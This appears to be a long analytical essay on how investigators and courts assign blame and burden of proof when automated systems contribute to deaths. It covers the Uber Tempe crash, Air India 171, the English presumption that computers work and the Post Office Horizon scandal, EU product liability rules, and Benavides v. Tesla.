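On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to supervise the system.

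The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash reconstructed the software's behaviour from its logs. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed its response by a second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid braking for false alarms. The system was at fault even where the software worked as specified.

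The NTSB nevertheless began its probable cause with Vasquez, finding that she had failed to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of adequate measures against complacency, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

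This order is defensible. Uber knew that its software was unfinished and had put a person in the car to catch its mistakes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It also addressed its recommendations to Uber, government bodies and an association of state vehicle officials, so the recommendations could affect more than one driver.

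But the statement of probable cause omits the software's failure to classify Herzberg, which the report describes elsewhere. The strength of the evidence cannot explain the omission, because the logs recorded that failure as clearly as a camera inside the car recorded Vasquez looking down. Under the ATSB's tests, both would count as contributing factors. Uber's decision months earlier to cut each test car's crew from two people to one would also count if it probably made lapses of attention more likely or harder to catch.

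Putting Vasquez first was therefore a judgement about importance. The ATSB refuses to rank contributing factors because it believes that rankings depend on what each party wants from the inquiry, and that readers use them to assign blame. After the Bangkok overrun, critics said its report should have put more emphasis on the captain's decision to cancel an aborted landing. The ATSB replied that the decision was one of five crew actions that had contributed, and that it could trace the other four to conditions that might cause another accident.

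### Air India 171

In Tempe, the records showed what both the driver and the software had done. Investigators of Air India flight 171 also have recordings, but the main dispute is about something the recorders may not have captured.

The Boeing 787 crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground, according to India TV News' *Pilot error or electronic failure?* (2026). In a preliminary report a month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) found that the two engines' fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" within about a second of each other. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The switches returned to "run" about ten seconds later, too late for the engines to recover.

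The AAIB did not say why the switches had moved. A pilot has to lift each switch over a lock before moving it, which makes accidental movement less likely. However, the preliminary report noted that in 2018 the US aviation regulator had warned that some Boeing aircraft had switches with disengaged locks. The warning was advisory, and Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections. Data recorders log the state of a switch but cannot show whether someone moved it by hand.

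On the ATSB's scale, it is virtually certain that the engines lost their fuel supply and that this caused the crash. The evidence about what moved the switches, the previous link in the causal chain, is much weaker. One possible explanation is that a pilot moved them deliberately, and even the ATSB would require extra care before making a finding of that kind.

Later evidence has been easy to misread. In July 2026 a junior aviation minister, Murlidhar Mohol, told parliament that a detailed examination of a fuel switch had found "no abnormality". IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) presented this as a finding about the aircraft that crashed. But The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) said that the regulator had ordered the test after a pilot reported a defect on a different Air India 787 in February 2026.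 Mohol's quoted reply fits that account better. If so, the result shows only that one switch on another aircraft was sound. Boeing, which has an interest in the answer, did the examination. Mohol added that the complete thrust control module, which contains the switches, was still being inspected.

GE Aerospace, which made the crashed aircraft's engines, has also given investigators an analysis of them. Free Press Journal's *Jet Engine Manufacturer GE Aerospace Submits AI-171 Engines' Analysis To AAIB* reported in June 2026 that the analysis was meant to check for mechanical or electrical failure. It may help to rule out an engine fault but is less likely to show why the switches moved.

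Mehta's *Air India AI 171 Crash* reports that on 18 November 2026 the government told India's Supreme Court that the final report was almost complete and asked for another two to three weeks. Petitioners complained of repeated delays and asked for an independent inquiry. Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026) reported that the government opposed a separate investigation. By early December the AAIB had apparently not published its report, so there was no official finding that either pilot or the aircraft was at fault.

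### When readers treat a probable cause as a verdict

Many people did not wait for investigators to name a cause. Within days of the preliminary report, American newspapers cited unnamed officials who suspected the captain. The AAIB had named no cause, but it had paraphrased one exchange from the cockpit without publishing a transcript or identifying the speakers. *Ahmedabad Plane Crash* (2026) reported that, on the first anniversary of the crash, the authorities were still asking the public and media to avoid premature conclusions.

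The main objection to naming a probable cause is that the public, employers and prosecutors can treat it as a finding of guilt, even though investigators may intend it as a basis for prevention. RAND's researchers reported that people involved in air crash litigation called the NTSB's findings a "roadmap to liability". American law bars litigants from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but their lawyers can still read the reports and build a case on the same theory.

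The aftermath in Tempe fits the objection but doesn't prove it. An Arizona prosecutor decided in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. That November, the NTSB listed Vasquez's conduct first, as the probable cause, and in 2020 a grand jury charged her with negligent homicide. She was the only person to face criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB's wording may have had no effect on this, because police had already investigated her use of the phone and called the crash avoidable in 2018.

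Defenders of the practice reply that careful wording and limits on how reports are used can prevent misreadings. Investigators can attach a defined probability to each finding, list contributing factors without ranking them, and leave out names. Lawmakers can keep the reports out of court.

The legal rules are the stronger part of this reply because a judge can enforce them. Careful wording has worked less well, even with expert readers. After the Lockhart River crash, the ATSB found that limits in CASA's oversight had made it harder for the regulator to detect problems in the airline's safety management. CASA's chief executive publicly rejected the idea that his agency had "caused the errors on the flight deck", which the ATSB had never claimed. CASA later told the ATSB that stressing differences in definitions would not prevent blame, because a complex explanation would be lost once it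 was cut down to a press release and then a sound bite.

The nurse would have less protection than an airline pilot in Australia. If the hospital conducts its own review of the death, the managers who decide what probably caused it may also decide whether she keeps her job. A two-in-three probability would be reasonable grounds for warning other hospitals about the blank blood pressure field. But if the managers also use the review to discipline her, they can no longer justify that threshold by saying the review is only about prevention.

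## The view that a computer is presumed to have worked

The hospital's managers could avoid estimating probabilities by assuming that the triage software worked. Criminal courts in England and Wales likewise presume that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) is a call for evidence on whether to change this rule. In it, the minister Sarah Sackman summed up the presumption as "the computer is always right" until somebody demonstrates otherwise.

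On paper, once there is evidence that the software may not have been working, the prosecution has to prove that it was. Mason (2025), a retired barrister who has long campaigned against the presumption, argues in a response to the ministry, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, that the defence need only cast some doubt on the system's reliability. The rule's fairness therefore depends on how hard it is for a defendant to raise that doubt.

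### From section 69 to the presumption

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to use a computer-produced document to prove a fact. They had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault could not have affected the document.

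Prosecutors could sometimes meet this requirement easily. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills were working and did not require her to be a computer expert.

In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, consulted on replacing section 69 with a presumption. The Post Office was one of the prosecuting bodies that replied. According to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*, its criminal law division called the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and said the defence could always argue that a machine was faulty. The Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999 without replacing it. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that this revived an older common-law presumption. Judges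 had developed that presumption for mechanical instruments, long before national accounting systems ran on software.

### The case for presuming that computers work

Most computers work most of the time, and almost every prosecution now uses some computer evidence. A fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents. If the prosecution had to call an engineer to vouch for each phone, mail server and speed camera, trials would take longer and cost more, and most of the engineers would have no fault to report. Presuming that the computer worked lets courts save that effort for cases in which someone disputes the evidence.

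The Law Commission also thought section 69 addressed the wrong problem. In its view, most computer errors were either obvious at once or came from wrong information typed in, and proving that the machine was working did not rule out the second kind. A company that received a printout from another firm also could not easily vouch for that firm's computer.

The Commission expected the presumption to be fair to defendants. According to *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025), the Commission assumed that a defendant would need only minimal evidence to rebut the presumption, and that courts would not convict someone who had no means of challenging the system.

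This argument is a good one for the time on a text message, because the phone's owner can usually say whether the time looks wrong, and the recipient's phone and the network hold their own records of the message. It is much weaker for a system whose errors look like a user's dishonesty and whose only detailed records belong to the accuser.

### Horizon

The Post Office began introducing such a system, Horizon, in 1999. Fujitsu supplied it, and it kept the accounts of branches across the country. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch. The Post Office could also prosecute subpostmasters itself, without involving the police or the Crown Prosecution Service.

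Between 1991 and Horizon's arrival, an average of six subpostmasters or their staff were convicted each year. Computer Weekly puts the later increase at 766%, which would mean about 52 a year. The Ministry of Justice refers to "hundreds" of wrongful convictions, and Computer Weekly reports more than 900. These figures cannot show how much of the increase came from the change in the law, because Horizon began producing false shortfalls at almost the same time.

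In 2010 a jury found Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, guilty of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. She had blamed Horizon but could not identify a fault, and her lawyers and their expert depended on the Post Office and Fujitsu for the data that might have revealed one. Mason argues that the prosecuting barrister relied on the presumption at her trial. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

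She needed evidence of a fault to make the Post Office prove that Horizon worked, but she needed the Post Office's records to find that evidence. Mason adds that judges often refuse requests for such records on procedural grounds or because of the claimed cost. A defendant who cannot say what went wrong is easily accused of requesting records only in the hope of finding something useful.

Hundreds of subpostmasters eventually sued the Post Office together. In *Bates v Post Office (No. 6: Horizon Issues)* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser examined Fujitsu's internal error records with the help of experts from both sides. He found that bugs could and did cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. These faults did not fit the Law Commission's picture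 of computer error, because they were not obvious and the people typing in the figures had not caused them.

An ordinary defendant could not have mounted a challenge on that scale. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

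### Was the presumption to blame?

New Law Journal reported that the ministry attributes the scandal's miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. Changing the presumption might not have prevented them, because a prosecutor could still have hidden the bugs. At Misra's trial, a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution about how Horizon worked, so the jury did not convict her on an untested presumption alone. The Post Office would probably have called the same engineer if the law had required it to prove that Horizon was reliable.

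The presumption also appears surprisingly rarely in the law reports. The solicitor Graham Smith, whose response Mason discusses, found almost no appeal cases outside road traffic law in which a party had explicitly relied on it. Mason replies that parties may still have invoked it in unreported trials, which is plausible but hard to measure.

Section 69 did not always protect people either. In February 2026 Beamish described a Northumberland postmistress whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. According to Parallel Parliament, she had just received the letter overturning her conviction. He also described June Tooby, who used Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program, and represented herself in court. She told the judge why she thought the computer was wrong, but he dismissed the idea out of hand.

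The presumption let the Post Office bring a case without first checking Horizon for bugs, and it made a subpostmaster's request for the error records look like a distraction from the case against her. It did not create or conceal the bugs. A new rule about who has to prove reliability would help only if it also gave the defence access to the error records.

### The Welsh nurses

In *R v Cahill and Pugh*, prosecutors accused two nurses at a hospital in Bridgend of wilful neglect. The nurses had written down blood glucose readings for their patients, but the database that collected results from the hospital's glucose meters had no matching entries. The prosecution inferred that the nurses had made up the readings without doing the tests.

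The inference relied on the database being complete. It emerged at the trial that an engineer from the meters' manufacturer had removed data from the database. The judge excluded the computer evidence, and the case collapsed.

The nurses faced missing entries, which are harder to challenge than the false entries the subpostmasters faced because there is nothing to examine. A nurse could swear that she had pricked a patient's finger, but she could not have known what an engineer later did to the database. Even section 69 might not have helped if the meters and the database had both been working properly on the night of each test.

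### What reformers propose

Responses to the ministry's call for evidence largely agreed that the presumption was unsafe, but differed on what should replace it.

The simplest answer is to make the prosecution prove that its computer evidence is reliable. Lawal and colleagues would require proof beyond reasonable doubt. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill in February 2026 that would have brought back section 69. The ministry had already warned that section 69, which dates from 1984, could today cover everything from a bank's accounting software to text messages and social media posts.

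Her redrafted amendment in March dealt with most of that problem. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, or that the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge, so an undisputed text message would not have required an engineer. For any other computer evidence, the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

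Others would vary the scrutiny by type of software. The ministry suggested a single dividing line between evidence that software generates and evidence that a device merely records. New rules would apply to accounting programs, automated fraud detectors and reports from the handheld devices that hospital staff use to log patient care, but not to photographs, breathalyser readings or data extracted from phones. Mason objects that the software used to extract phone data also has bugs. He thinks the Law Commission made a similar mistake in the 1990s, when it based its recommendation on simple breath-testing devices.

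Lawal and colleagues propose three tiers of scrutiny: the least for regulated devices that follow fixed rules, more for semi-automated technologies, and the most for complex systems that produce probabilities, including those built with machine learning. This makes sense for police facial recognition, but a court could go wrong by treating complexity as a measure of danger. Horizon produced false debts without machine learning, and its outputs looked like ordinary sums.

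A third proposal, from Lawal and colleagues, is that manufacturers, police and prosecutors should hand over error reports, maintenance and update histories, transaction logs, and details of any remote access. A judge could then examine the system's reliability at a pre-trial hearing. This comes closest to providing what the subpostmasters lacked, since Fujitsu's error records and its remote access were central to the 2019 judgment.

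Mason would put the details in a code of practice or rule of court that experts could keep up to date. The parties would first agree on the evidence that nobody disputes. For the rest, the court would order technical disclosure and expert evaluation. He takes the disclosure steps from recommendations that he and eight other lawyers and computing specialists published in 2021. The procedure is practical, but its value depends heavily on what a defendant must say to put evidence in dispute. If "I did not take the money, so the computer must be wrong" is not enough, defendants would still need evidence of a fault to get the disclosure that could reveal one. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, raised the same problem with the government in March 2026, asking how someone could challenge a glitch without proper access to the system.

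The disclosure proposal is the most important of these, provided that defendants can have known bugs disclosed to them without first producing evidence of a fault. The redrafted amendment would also give prosecutors a reason to look for bugs early, because a court could exclude their evidence if they did not. Civil law offers a more drastic remedy, which is to put the burden of proof on whoever holds the records.

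### Ministers' worries and the slow response

The government's main worry is that changing the rule would cause delays. Ministers in successive governments warned in April and December 2024 that a change could affect almost every criminal case (reproduced in Parallel Parliament). The call for evidence made the same point about fraud, sexual offences and high-volume driving cases. Kidron answered that if computer evidence is so pervasive, it is all the more important that it not be above the law.

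Other countries' experience gives some reason to doubt the warning. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, described a letter from the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, on how they treat such evidence. France requires proof that the evidence is reliable and unaltered. Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. In the March debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, Arbuthnot said that these countries' criminal courts "have not ground to a halt". That is a fair answer to the claim that stricter rules are unworkable, though it does not show how much time they add.

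The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025, and the ministry promised a summary of the responses. Ten months later, Levitt told impatient peers that the government was listening but had limited "bandwidth". Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments, the second after Levitt indicated that she preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026), and the presumption remained in place.

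Two days later the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, considered a draft. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The committee approved the draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. Its next amendments, the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly came into force on 5 October and did not change the hearsay rules, where the draft belonged. By early December the ministry had apparently neither published its summary nor replaced the presumption.

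The draft may not change much even if the committee adopts it. It is meant to make lawyers comply with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One covers business records. The other applies when a computer's output depends on information a person supplied, and requires proof that the information was accurate. In the triage case, that would prompt lawyers to ask whether someone had entered the man's blood pressure, but not what the software did with a blank field. Arbuthnot was willing to accept new procedure rules as a first step, but said they would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. He also asked Levitt to deal with the civil courts, which the call for evidence had not covered.

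### A model with a known error rate

The presumption was designed for computers, such as breathalysers and accounting systems, whose output is used as evidence of something that happened elsewhere. The court has to decide whether to believe that output. The triage software's log can be used in this way, for example to show when the man arrived, but its ranking is part of what investigators have to explain.

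An accounting program works correctly if it gets the sums right, so a single wrong total is a fault. A model that has learned from past cases is expected to make some mistakes. If the vendor's tests show that it ranks 99% of patients correctly, it can run as designed and still rank one patient in a hundred wrongly. A court that presumed the model was "operating correctly" would have to decide what that meant.

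On a broad reading, the court would presume that this man's ranking was right. The known error rate is already evidence that the ranking might be wrong, so the defence could rebut the presumption in every case, and the presumption would serve little purpose. On a narrow reading, the court would presume only that the software had not malfunctioned. That would be much harder to rebut, but it would leave open whether the ranking was wrong.

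The overall error rate can also understate the chance that the software made a mistake in a case where the patient died. Suppose the software ranks 10,000 patients and places 100 of them too low. If 5% of those 100 die while waiting, and 0.05% of the other 9,900 do, there will be about five deaths in each group. The software was right about 99% of the patients, but it made a mistake in about half of the deaths, which are the cases that would be investigated. These numbers are invented, but whenever wrong rankings make deaths more likely, they will be more common among the deaths than among patients as a whole.

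Lawal and colleagues therefore want prosecutors to acknowledge that errors in these systems are important evidence for the defence. They know of no British case in which a court has examined the reliability of the police's probabilistic tools as evidence. They report that a judge in Cleveland, Ohio, compared a facial recognition match to a tip from an anonymous informant and held that the match did not justify a search warrant. Investigators could likewise treat the ranking as a reason to look further, not as a fact about how ill the man was.

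American rule-makers have considered a more general test. Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard that applies to experts, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. But the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) did not recommend action on the proposal in May, and the committee revised it and planned further study.

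None of these rules would justify the manager's draft, which concluded that the software was working normally and that the nurse should have seen how ill the man was. If "working normally" means that the ranking was right, the man belonged ninth, and the nurse was right to follow the ranking and should not be blamed. If it means only that the software ran as designed, the ranking may have been wrong, and the presumption does not rule out a system fault.

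The hospital could consistently blame her only by saying that it knew the software made mistakes and relied on nurses to catch them, much as Uber relied on its safety driver. It would then have to show that it had told her how often the ranking was wrong, and that she had the time and information to spot a mistake with fourteen people waiting.

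## The view that whoever holds the records should carry the burden

Subpostmasters accused on the basis of Horizon's figures could not show the software was wrong without records held by their accuser and its supplier. One remedy is a rule that if the records are missing, the party that should have kept them loses.

In the triage case, the vendor decided what the software would log, and the hospital decided how long to keep the entries. Either could have preserved that night's log for the price of some storage, while the nurse and the dead man's family had no way to preserve it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should often place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

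The usual burden of proof also rewards bad record-keeping. If the family has to prove a system fault, every lost log helps the vendor, even when it was lost through carelessness. A vendor that loses the case whenever logs are missing has a reason to keep them, because they are its best defence against claims over deaths its software did not cause.

### Two older forms of the idea

In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. Since the goldsmith did not produce the stones, the judge told the jury to assume they were the finest that would fit the setting. Lawyers call this an adverse inference, meaning that the court infers that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence.

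The inference that missing records were unfavourable to their holder makes sense if the holder hid or destroyed them, because people rarely hide what helps them. It is much weaker when a server overwrites every log on a schedule, whatever the log contains. Since 2015, Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has allowed a judge to tell jurors to presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it.

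Judges can also keep the question from the jury. In *Mannion v. Ameri-Can Freight Systems Incorporated* (2021), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona refused to let jurors decide whether the defendants had destroyed evidence and, if so, hold it against them. A family whose hospital lost the logs through routine overwriting would therefore get little from an adverse inference. The argument about storage costs still applies to them, because it depends on who could have prevented the gap rather than on what can be inferred from it.

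The other older form of this view comes from banking. If a customer denies authorising a payment, Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015) requires the bank to prove that it authenticated and accurately recorded the transaction, and that no technical breakdown affected it. The bank's record that someone used the card or password is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment, committed fraud or was grossly negligent. The bank must produce supporting evidence to show fraud or gross negligence.

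This is the closest model for the nurse, because it protects a person against an accuser that keeps the records. Under a similar rule, a surviving log showing that she clicked "accept" on the ranking would not by itself prove that she had been careless. The hospital would need more evidence, such as what was on her screen and how long she had to read it.

### The EU's new product liability rules

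The broadest recent version of this view is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Triage software that treated a blank blood pressure field as normal could therefore be defective even if it followed its specification.

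Under the directive, software is a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the defendant might otherwise hand over large volumes of unlabelled log data.

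In five situations the court then presumes part of the claimant's case. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Situation | What the court presumes | How it might arise with triage software |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect | The vendor withholds its record of how the model computed the ranking |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The software lacks a check for missing data that the law requires |
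| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | A defect | The software ranks patients in alphabetical order |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | A causal link | The software reads blank fields as normal, and a patient with a blank field dies waiting |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Nobody can reconstruct the ranking, but tests suggest that the software often ranks such patients too low |

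The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive therefore stops short of reversing the burden of proof in every case.

It also does less about lost logs than the first row suggests. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the vendor cannot hand over entries that the hospital's server has overwritten. The hospital held those entries, but it did not make the software, so the family would normally have no claim against it under the directive. Logs may also be deleted before the family sues. The family has three years to sue from when it knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, while the EU AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months.

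The last row requires the family to show that a defect or a causal link is "likely". If "likely" means more likely than not, this is the ordinary civil standard in the UK and Ireland, and the presumption adds little there. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must implement the directive too, so the presumption may help claimants there much less than in Germany, where civil judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true.

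European judges had already moved in this direction. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, the same court allowed national judges to infer both a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. The pacemaker ruling is especially useful for software because hospitals running the same version have the same code. Tests on another hospital's copy might reveal a defect even if the hospital where the incident occurred no longer has its logs.

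The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that a recent correction changed the original wording on the start date. Products already on the market before that date stay under the old rules, so the new ones generally would not cover a triage system that went on sale in 2025.

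Many member states were far behind in June, when Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that about a third had published draft bills. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) predicted that procedural requirements would differ between countries. A delay would hurt claimants, because a person generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. National judges can only interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

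### The AI law that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 after governments and the European Parliament failed to agree. It would have applied to claims that someone was at fault, including claims against organisations that used AI systems as well as those that made them.

Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to preserve and disclose evidence, in some cases before the injured person had sued. If a defendant in a lawsuit disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. If the claimant showed that a defendant had been at fault and that the AI system's output had led to the harm, the court could also have presumed a causal link between the fault and the output, provided one was reasonably likely.

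These rules would have filled part of the gap in the triage case. The family could have asked for an order against the hospital as well as the vendor, perhaps before the server reused the space. They would still have had to act quickly, since an order to preserve a log is useless once the log has been overwritten.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A crash in Florida shows how much can depend on one company's records. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that he drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending to look for it. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who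 were standing beside the SUV.

The car's computer packed its data into a file called a snapshot and sent it to Tesla. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt within moments, and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's control units to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive for him and said the data was corrupted.

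Benavides' family sued Tesla in 2021, and the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its index, didn't find the snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent it. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it contained. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, refused because starting the unit could trigger an update that overwrote the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead, and within minutes he found the data and proof that Tesla had received it.

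The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the alleged defect as proved. She refused both requests in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Tesla had held the snapshot all along, but she found too little evidence that it had withheld the data deliberately and called its failure negligent. The plaintiffs also had the data three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs of recovering and analysing it.

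The new European rule does not expressly require bad faith, so a court might presume a defect from a negligent failure to disclose. Even under that rule, the presumption might not have lasted until the verdict, because the plaintiffs had the evidence by then.

The two sides still disagreed after the data was recovered. An annotated video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs said the video showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that it showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

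In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. Hoodline's *Miami Judge Tells Tesla to Pay Up in $243 Million Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed its third, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total. McGee had already settled. Under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes a victim because a third party also contributed to the harm. A European court that found the car defective could therefore have made Tesla pay the victims' full compensation. Tesla could then have recovered part of the money from McGee if national law allowed.

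In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that its handling of the data after the crash could not show whether the car had been defective before it. Bloom had ruled the data handling irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. Tesla is right about the design, since losing a file does not change how a car brakes. Concealment could still be evidence of what a company believed about its product, but Bloom had already found too little evidence that Tesla had concealed anything on purpose. Nobody can tell how much the dispute affected the jury, although one of the plaintiffs' experts told the press that it explained the punitive award.

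Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

The plaintiffs won under the ordinary burden of proof, so the case does not show that courts need to reverse it. But they got the snapshot only because the police had kept a damaged computer for five years and a specialist knew how to read it. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. After such a crash, a family would depend entirely on the company's own search.

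### Would makers pay for harms they did not cause?

Businesses object that rulings like this turn manufacturers into insurers. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) blames the crash on McGee's recklessness and predicts that companies will drop new safety features to avoid large verdicts. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

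These are mainly complaints about what counts as a defect and about the size of the award. They would have more force against a reversed burden, under which a company could have to pay even though no one had shown a defect. Suppose that 100 patients die after a low ranking, that all the logs are missing, and that the software was at fault in 30 of the deaths. If neither side can prove its case without the logs, 30 families wrongly go without compensation when the burden is on them, and the vendor wrongly pays 70 when the burden is on it. The reversed burden is worse if we count only the number of wrong results.

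Its defenders can answer that the two mistakes are not equally harmful, because a vendor can insure itself and spread the cost over its customers, while a bereaved family cannot. They can also argue that a vendor facing 70 undeserved payments will probably start keeping logs, which would let courts decide more of the later claims on evidence. That is a good reason to hold missing records against a vendor that could have prevented the loss, but it does not justify making the vendor pay because a hospital overwrote its own logs or a fire destroyed a well-kept archive. The European requirement that a defect be likely also excludes some of the weakest claims, though it helps fewer families.

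### Care, logging and privacy

Another worry is that operators will become careless if the manufacturer pays. A driver has a strong reason to watch the road whatever the law says because his own life is at risk, but a hospital risks other people's lives. If the family can recover everything from the vendor, the hospital may be under less pressure to hire enough nurses. Regulators, the family's right to sue the hospital for negligence, and the vendor's right to recover a share from the hospital would restore some of that pressure. The directive also allows a court to reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault. It leaves claims between the vendor and the hospital to national law, so the hospital's incentives will vary by country.

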